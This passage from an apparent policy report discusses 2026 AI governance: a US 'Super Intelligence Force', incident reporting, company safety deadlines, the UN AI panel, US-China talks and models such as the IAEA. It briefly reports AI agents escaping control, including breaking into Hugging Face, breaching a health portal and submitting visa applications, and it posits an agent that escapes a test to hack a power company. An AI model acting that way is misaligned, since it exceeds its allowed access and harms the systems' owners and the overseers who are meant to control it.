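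A government can raise *P* by imposing a legal duty, but it can also lower *R*. In US aviation, NASA collects confidential safety reports on behalf of the regulator, which generally does not use them to punish the senders. The secure reporting channels suggested by the Federation of American Scientists would serve the same purpose. The Force has a harder task because its small group of leaders includes both Michael, who designs the reporting system, and Ferguson, who heads an agency that can sue the companies. Companies may tell Michael less if they expect Ferguson to see it.

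The government would also have to decide what counts as an incident. Users try to jailbreak popular models all the time, so requiring companies to report every attempt would overwhelm officials with trivial reports. The SEC's rule on cyberattacks covers only those that matter to investors, and a listed company must disclose such an attack within four business days of deciding that it meets this test. A similar rule for AI would leave companies considerable discretion unless it defined incidents more precisely.

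Even a good system for reporting incidents would miss some of the warning signs of an intelligence explosion, because faster AI research would not count as an incident. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigned for the Pentagon committee, has proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models, according to *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 26 October 2026). These disclosures would give officials some of the indicators that Chan and colleagues want governments to track. The Force does not seem to have adopted the proposal.

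### The Justice Department's task force

On 5 November the Justice Department announced a task force of its own, based on a memorandum dated 13 October. It has representatives from several parts of the department, including the FBI and the National Security Division. According to National Law Review, it will coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI, recommend which to prioritise, and write guidance on prosecutions and on how to judge a company's precautions. It will also be the department's main point of contact with the Super Intelligence Force.

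This gives the Force a route to enforcement, but the memorandum is mostly about people who misuse AI, such as foreign agents, organised criminals and fraudsters. How prosecutors would deal with AI agents that act without instructions is less clear. Clayton said of AI products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible". But the main US law against hacking applies to intentional access, and a company could argue that nobody intended what its agents did. Victims might still sue the company for negligence. Clayton's principle therefore reflects policy more than settled law.

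At the task force's request, prosecutors are to notify it when they seek to open an investigation involving AI and before they bring charges or settle. They do not appear to need its approval. National Law Review expects the extra step to slow investigations and give companies' lawyers another set of officials to lobby. But two offices would be less likely to investigate the same company without knowing about each other.

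### Deadlines for the companies

On 3 December the Force's leaders met representatives of the six companies and agreed dates for parts of the accord, which had none before. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) sets out the commitments:

- By 31 December 2026, each company forms an internal team and hires an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It also announces how it will introduce controls to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways".
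- By 31 January 2027, it has minimum internal standards for these controls and "will aim" to have an independent committee of its board review whether it complies with the accord.

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's judgement that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement". The meeting makes failure easier to see, since anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has an auditor. But the accord is still not binding, and the companies will choose and presumably pay their own auditors. In finance, where Clayton looks for models, a similar conflict of interest contributed to the Enron scandal, and Congress responded in 2002 by creating a board to inspect auditors, for which the accord has no known equivalent.

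The Force will also have little time to learn from the results. If the companies take until the second deadline, the Force will have twelve days to study their standards before its own report is due. An auditor hired in late December will hardly have started work by then.

### The elections and Congress

The elections of 3 November 2026 did not directly affect the Force, because Trump had created it without Congress, but they could affect whether its recommendations become law. The new Congress meets in early January, and bills the old one has not passed will lapse. If the Force recommends a legal duty to report incidents, the new Congress will decide whether to enact it about six weeks into its term, and Trump could veto a version he considered too restrictive.

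Congress could also create a commission on advanced AI. In 2023 a group led by Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Ken Buck, a Republican, proposed a national AI commission of 20 members, with each party choosing half. Their bill lapsed, and Congress does not seem to have approved a successor by early December 2026. Such a commission would be more independent than the Force, since a president could not choose all its members or close it at will, but it would probably be much slower. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence delivered its final report about two and a half years after Congress created it. At that pace, a commission approved in January 2027 would report in mid-2029.

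### Arguments for and against the Force

The argument for a single coordinating office is older than the Force. The Federation of American Scientists' suggestion for an AI risk hub was based on it. That hub was partly inspired by the National Counterterrorism Center, which is part of the office that Clayton runs. If an AI agent interfered with the controls of several water plants, the plants' owners would know what had failed, the AI company would have the agent's records, and the FBI might know of similar cases. One office could put these facts together and tell other plants what to look for.

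The Force has already done some of this. At the December meeting, its members and the companies repeated the government's assessment that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography, the codes that protect data, posed no "immediate and widespread threat". If people had feared that their bank accounts were no longer secure, a prompt joint statement could have prevented panic.

Critics of the Force doubt that coordination is enough. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, told CNN that the Force had no durable strategy authorised by Congress. Another Democrat, Josh Gottheimer, questioned whether it would provide concrete protections or serve as public relations. Politico reported that the White House had not told several influential Republican senators about the plan beforehand. This could hurt the Force if it needs their votes for a new law.

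Trahan's point about durability is sound. A president can dissolve a body that a president created, and the Force may expire two years before the next president takes office. The Pentagon committee, which is based on a statute, continues until the end of 2027. The Force could still have a lasting effect if its recommendations became law, or if the companies kept the controls and auditors they promised.

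Another difficulty is that the Force has to both promote the industry and police it. Trump said that it would keep America ahead in AI and protect Americans' interests. These aims can be compatible, since customers are unlikely to trust systems that break into other companies' computers, but they conflict when a safeguard would delay an important model by six months. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear reactors until the mid-1970s, when Congress split it up because the same officials were doing both jobs, and gave regulation to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Combining the two jobs is defensible in a body that only advises the president and is not a regulator, because somebody in government has to weigh safety against progress. That argument would not justify putting the same officials permanently in charge of enforcement.

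### What is lost by starting after the incidents

The Force has no full record of earlier problems, so it has to begin with cases that companies happened to disclose or that victims and reporters discovered. If companies had been reporting to the government since 2024, officials could tell whether agents were escaping control more often or people were merely noticing it more. A reporting duty might also have shortened the visa incident, which lasted about three months, but only if Anthropic had noticed the first applications when its agents submitted them.

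Recent incidents also shape what a new body works on. The Force has started with breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, for good reason, but it does not seem to have agreed on a trigger for emergency action if AI begins to improve itself rapidly. A body founded in a year with fewer incidents would have found it easier to work on dangers that had not yet made the news.

Negotiating rules is also harder. MacAskill and Moorhouse argued that parties agree more easily on fair rules before they know their own position. By October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic already knew that their agents had caused incidents. Companies in that position benefit from narrow definitions and light penalties, while a competitor with a cleaner record might prefer stricter rules.

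However, the incidents gave the Force much better information than an earlier body would have had. Planners in 2016 could hardly have guessed that a model under test would apply for visas. Public alarm probably also made the industry more willing to cooperate. The six companies accepted dated commitments nine weeks after signing the accord, whereas the AAAI panel and the White House subcommittee of 2016, which worked before any comparable incident, secured nothing similar.

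These advantages depended on the first incidents doing limited damage, which nobody could have counted on. They also do not justify delaying the simplest work. A desk of five people to receive reports would cost about $0.9 million a year at the salaries assumed earlier, and could have started with a list of contacts at each company and a draft definition of a serious incident. Officials did not need to agree on a date for AGI to do either. The Force could then have spent its 120 days deciding which parts of a working system to make compulsory.

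## The United Nations panel and other international bodies

The Super Intelligence Force works for the American president, but the AI systems it deals with can do harm anywhere. In 2026 Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Australians have no vote on how the US government supervises OpenAI. The United Nations now has a scientific panel that reports to all its members, and the United States and China have begun talks about AI. So far neither can compel a company or a government to act.

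### Why national preparation may not be enough

*Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report by the UN Secretary-General's AI Advisory Body, called the need for global governance "irrefutable". Companies build AI with minerals and training data from all over the world, and the finished systems affect people far from the developers.

Competition between countries is a second reason. UNCPGA's *Governance van de overgang naar kunstmatige algemene intelligentie (AGI)* (2025) is the Dutch edition of a report by nine experts for the UN Council of Presidents of the General Assembly, a body of former Assembly presidents. The experts argue that the race to be first to build AGI pushes companies to work on capabilities instead of safety, and that governments behave similarly. Scientists have sometimes agreed on limits among themselves, as biologists did at Asilomar in 1975, but they were not racing for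 a military or commercial lead.

A simple model shows how careful governments can end up in this position. Two countries each choose to develop AI carefully or to hurry. A country that hurries alone gains a lead worth *G* and costs its rival the same amount. Each country that hurries also raises the probability of a disaster by *δ*, and the disaster would do damage *D* to each of them. A government that considers only its own country will hurry if

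*G* > *δ* × *D*

Suppose *G* is $1 trillion, *D* is $10 trillion and *δ* is 5%. The results, in trillions of dollars, are these:

| | B is careful | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −1.5, B: +0.5 |
| A hurries | A: +0.5, B: −1.5 | A: −1, B: −1 |

A and B each do better by hurrying, whatever the other does. So both hurry and lose $1 trillion each, although neither would have lost anything if both had been careful.

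The conflict is smaller than it appears in the model, because much preparation does not slow anyone down. A country does not fall behind by writing an emergency plan or training inspectors, so a national committee can do this work alone. The difficulty arises with safeguards that would delay an important AI model.

An international body could change the result in three ways. Better evidence might persuade both governments that *δ* was above 10%, and then each would be careful for its own sake. Inspectors could let each country check that the other was keeping an agreement. Joint research could reduce *G*, since neither country would get far ahead.

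### How the UN panel works

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence on 26 August 2025, without a vote. World leaders had promised the panel eleven months earlier in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology. The Assembly's resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), sets out the panel's rules.

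The Secretary-General publishes criteria for panel members and invites applications. Governments can also nominate people, and every candidate must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their judgement. The Secretary-General then recommends 40 candidates, considering expertise, region and gender, and the Assembly appoints them for three years. Members serve as individuals and do not represent their governments. UN employees cannot join, and no more than two members can share a nationality or an employer.

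The Assembly appointed the first members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. They held their first meeting on 3 March, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The members elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped develop deep learning, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs.

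The panel must produce an annual summary report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". It can also write shorter briefs on particular subjects, set up working groups and consult outside experts. But its task is to assess existing research, and the resolution gives it no right to test models or demand information from companies. It must also leave out military uses of AI, which may be hard to do because the same model can find weaknesses in a hospital's software or an army's.

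The panel presents its report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the same resolution created. Governments, companies and other groups meet there for up to two days a year, alternately in Geneva and New York. The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with ambassadors from El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. They write a non-binding summary. The co-chairs of the 2027 meeting in New York must also try to get governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities.

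The resolution does not give the panel its own budget. The Secretary-General has to find staff "within existing resources", and countries, foundations and companies can make voluntary contributions. AI companies could therefore help pay for an assessment of their own products, although the UN must disclose the contributions. The arrangement is cheap, but it makes the panel depend on other UN offices and on donors who may lose interest.

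The Assembly can decide whether to continue the panel when it reviews the Global Digital Compact during the session that begins in September 2027. The members' terms last until early 2029, so the Assembly could close the panel before then.

### What the panel has published

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's main publication by late 2026 was its *Preliminary Report*, released on 1 July. A fuller report is due in 2027, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. The *Preliminary Report* appeared 21 months after the leaders' promise but only four months after the members first met, so most of that time was spent negotiating the rules and choosing members.

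Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists the report's seven subjects, which range from the science of AI to the economy, human rights and child safety. The panel found that more than a billion people used conversational AI every week, but that developers had trained models for only a small fraction of the world's 7,000 or more languages. The United States had 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest AI supercomputers and China had 15%. Most countries, including rich ones, lacked the expertise to assess the most capable models.

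dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks* reports that the panel expected AI agents to "soon" complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks. The panel found no scientific guarantee that agents would follow instructions, growing evidence of cases in which they had not, and no reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems.

The panel told policymakers that by the time evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it. Its procedure adds to this problem. In The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026), Ressa explains that the members included a finding only if it had broad scientific consensus. This makes the findings hard to dismiss. But if 30 members expected AGI by 2030 and ten did not, the forecast might be left out, even though governments would surely want to know that three-quarters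 of the panel held that view.

### Is AGI within the panel's remit?

The resolution asks the panel to assess the "opportunities, risks and impacts" of AI and does not restrict the panel to existing systems. The panel can therefore study AGI, except for its military uses, but the resolution does not mention AGI or require the panel to study it.

In May 2026 the United Nations panel had no working group on machine intelligence. Jerome Glenn, who chaired the nine experts on AGI, quotes Bengio's explanation in slides for the former General Assembly presidents (Glenn (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence*). One working group covered AI systems with aims their makers did not intend. But most members were more worried about present harms, inequality, human rights and the concentration of power, and members from both industry and universities resisted topics they considered hypothetical. Bengio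 expected the panel's report to mention deception by AI, but not the possibility that people could lose control as a result.

This is one co-chair's account, reported second-hand, and the published report seems to have gone somewhat further than he expected, since it discussed the lack of reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems. That is still different from planning for AGI, because a government could not learn from the report what to do in the first week after a company loses control of such a system.

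### The International AI Safety Report

UN News' *‘The science is here’* (2026) calls the UN panel's report the first global, independent scientific assessment of AI, though another group had already published a similar one, the International AI Safety Report. Governments commissioned that report after a summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. Its first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The UN panel has a stronger claim to being global because the General Assembly, where every member state has a vote, appointed its members.

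Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated people to an advisory panel that commented on drafts, but the writers had the final say over the text. The report focuses on general-purpose AI, which can do many different tasks, and reviews its capabilities, its risks and ways to manage them. Its subject is narrower than the UN panel's, so it could cover problems such as loss of control in more detail.

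They thought that AI progress up to 2030 might slow or level off, perhaps because data or energy ran short, might continue at its recent pace, or might accelerate dramatically if AI began to speed up AI research. A government can learn from this that it needs plans for very different futures, but not which future is most likely, so it would still need forecasts like those of the Forecasting Research Institute to decide how much to spend on each plan.

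The writers also made no policy recommendations. Choosing a policy requires judgements that evidence cannot settle, such as how much risk to accept in exchange for better medicines. Governments that disagree about regulation can still support the same review of the evidence. Even so, the United States, which had backed the first edition, reportedly declined to back the second.

Both reports are annual, which is slow for AI. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face later in the month that the UN panel published its findings, and the next full report is not due until 2027. Bengio's group responded by publishing two short updates between editions, in October and November 2025. The UN panel could use its thematic briefs in the same way.

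### The expert panel on AGI

At a meeting in Seoul in 2024, the former Assembly presidents decided to convene the AGI experts because earlier international work had dealt mainly with existing AI. The experts presented their work in Bratislava in April 2025 and made it public in May. dw2's *Governance of the transition to AGI* (2025), a post on a personal blog, quotes much of their mandate and report.

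The panel's nine members were Glenn, who runs the Millennium Project, a futures research organisation; Bengio; the computer scientist Stuart Russell; the Chinese policy scholar Lan Xue; Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype; Renan Araujo; Joon Ho Kwak; Mariana Todorova; and José Jaime Villalobos. All of them thought AGI might well arrive within the decade, and a panel that included people who expected it in 2050 might have asked for less.

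They wanted the General Assembly to hold a special session on AGI, where countries would consider four proposals:

- A global observatory would follow research relevant to AGI and give governments early warnings.
- An international system would certify AGI as secure and trustworthy.
- A UN convention would set shared aims, define levels of risk and establish "red lines" that developers must not cross. Measures for the riskier levels could include licences and joint research facilities.
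- A feasibility study would examine whether to create a UN agency for AGI, possibly similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

The proposals vary in detail. The report's section on certification only repeats a general sentence about the need for strong institutions. Glenn later explained in his slides that certifiers would verify that a system was under control, did not deceive people and conformed to human values. The UN panel's findings on control confirm that researchers do not yet know how to verify all of that, so a certificate might falsely reassure people. The observatory would be much easier to start, although companies would have to share their results.

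The experts considered the UN the only body well placed to include every country, and they found it hard to imagine global coordination without active UN leadership. But the panel that became the International AI Safety Report began outside the UN. The two countries that hold 90% of the computing power of the largest supercomputers are also negotiating directly with each other.

The response has mostly been further discussion. The Millennium Project announced in *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025) that it had formally submitted the report to the Assembly's president. *AGI Governance and the United Nations* (Glenn, 2025) mentions that guests discussed the report at a dinner for the next president, Annalena Baerbock. *A Necessary Precaution* (Fucsko, 2026) reports that supporters also issued an open letter through the Club of Rome, a group that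 studies long-term global problems. In May 2026, a year after publication, Glenn's slides still listed a special session as something for countries to request. No session seems to have been arranged by early December.

The former presidents can attract attention but have no vote in the Assembly. A special session would require current governments to spend time and political influence on AGI instead of other issues. SETI researchers had the same difficulty when they tried to get a government to put their rules on replying to aliens before a UN committee.

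### The dialogue between the United States and China

The model of two competing countries describes the United States and China better than it describes the UN's 193 members. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September 2026 and agreed to continue discussing AI. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the two sides would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that the Chinese side expected another round that month and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Officials had already held a first dialogue on AI during trade talks earlier in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

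The channel could keep either government from mistaking an accident for an attack. If an American company's agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, for example, Chinese officials might suspect the US government. A prompt warning could help them understand what had happened and stop the agent. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents. They would also need a threshold for alerts and probably technical staff to handle them.

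The United States does not yet have such a requirement, so its government might not know about an incident in time to warn anyone. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that officials had not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. On 17 November EconoTimes described it as still to come. Before leaving for China, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the countries would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Trump and Xi discussed AI there on 19 November, but by early December there seemed to be no public report of a separate session of the Dialogue or of the channel being used.

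In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent says the presidents agreed that people should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, but also that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". These rules differ, since an AI-controlled drone that fired at a single truck would break the first but perhaps not the second. The Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), reports Xi saying that AI should always remain under human control, without mentioning military decisions.

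Competition continued during the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips through data centres abroad, and China objected. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports pledges of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said September's results might already be close to the most the relationship allowed, according to VOA.

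Even a modest channel between the two countries is worth having, because it lowers the risk of misunderstanding without requiring either to slow down. It would not remove the incentive to hurry, because each government would still need to know what the other's laboratories were doing, and neither has agreed to inspections.

### The climate panel, the nuclear agency and the physics laboratory

People who want a stronger international body usually base their proposals on one of three existing organisations. These organisations do different jobs, and each would affect a different part of the model of two competing countries.

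The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses evidence, and government representatives approve its main summary line by line. The best reason to copy this for AI is that governments find it hard to reject conclusions they have approved. A shared estimate of *δ*, the danger added by hurrying, could give rivals a reason to be careful even if they do not trust each other. It would also help the many countries that cannot test advanced models.

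The main objection is that the process is too slow. The IPCC's sixth round of reports took from 2015 to 2023, and a review of AI that took eight years would describe systems no longer in use. Castro also objected that experts on AGI still disagree about the basics. The UN panel avoids some of the delay because it reports every year and its members do not need governments to approve each line, but governments may feel less committed to the result. Another difficulty is that AI companies keep much of the important evidence to themselves, whereas climate scientists publish their measurements.

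Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check countries' records of nuclear material, visit sites and use cameras and seals to detect whether anyone has diverted material to weapons. A similar agency for AI could address the fear of falling behind, because a country could agree to slow down and know whether its rival had done the same. Advanced AI needs large data centres with many specialised chips, which inspectors could count. Sam Altman of OpenAI has said the world may need something like the IAEA, according to Glenn's slides.

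The strongest argument against the comparison with the IAEA is that an AI agency would have to inspect the countries that lead in AI. Under the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, countries without such weapons must open all their nuclear material to the IAEA, but the five recognised nuclear powers need not. An AI agency that exempted the leaders in the same way would miss most of the danger, so the United States and China would have to accept checks that the nuclear powers did not. Inspectors might then learn secrets useful to a rival.

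Inspectors would also find it harder to know what to count. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and that amount doesn't shrink each year. If better software each year halved the computing power needed to train a dangerous model, an agency that began by watching data centres with 100,000 chips would have to watch centres with as few as 12,500 after three years. Someone who stole the finished model could run copies of it on far fewer chips.

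CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, pools research. Twelve countries founded it in 1954 to build machines that few of them could have afforded alone. A similar laboratory for AI could give researchers from many countries access to computing power and let them work together on safety. If its members also shared the most advanced models, no country would gain much by hurrying ahead, so *G* would fall.

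But CERN's founders could share everything because particle physics offered little immediate military or commercial advantage. CERN's convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results. Countries with a lead in AI would have strong reasons to keep their best work at home, and publishing a dangerous model would make it available to everyone, including terrorists. A shared laboratory could also become another competitor in the race. Cost is another problem. CERN spends roughly $1.5 billion a year, about 0.2% of what four American technology companies planned to invest in 2026. A laboratory that worked only on safety would be cheaper and its findings easier to share, but it would do less to reduce the advantage of being first.

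The three organisations also took different lengths of time to set up. The IPCC finished its first assessment in 1990, less than two years after its first meeting. The IAEA opened in 1957, about three and a half years after President Eisenhower proposed it, and its full inspections depended on a treaty that came into force in 1970. CERN took nearly five years from the first public proposal to its founding. At the same pace, an inspection agency proposed in December 2026 would open in mid-2030, shortly before Metaculus's forecast date for the first general AI system. A joint laboratory proposed the same month would open in the second half of 2031, after that date.
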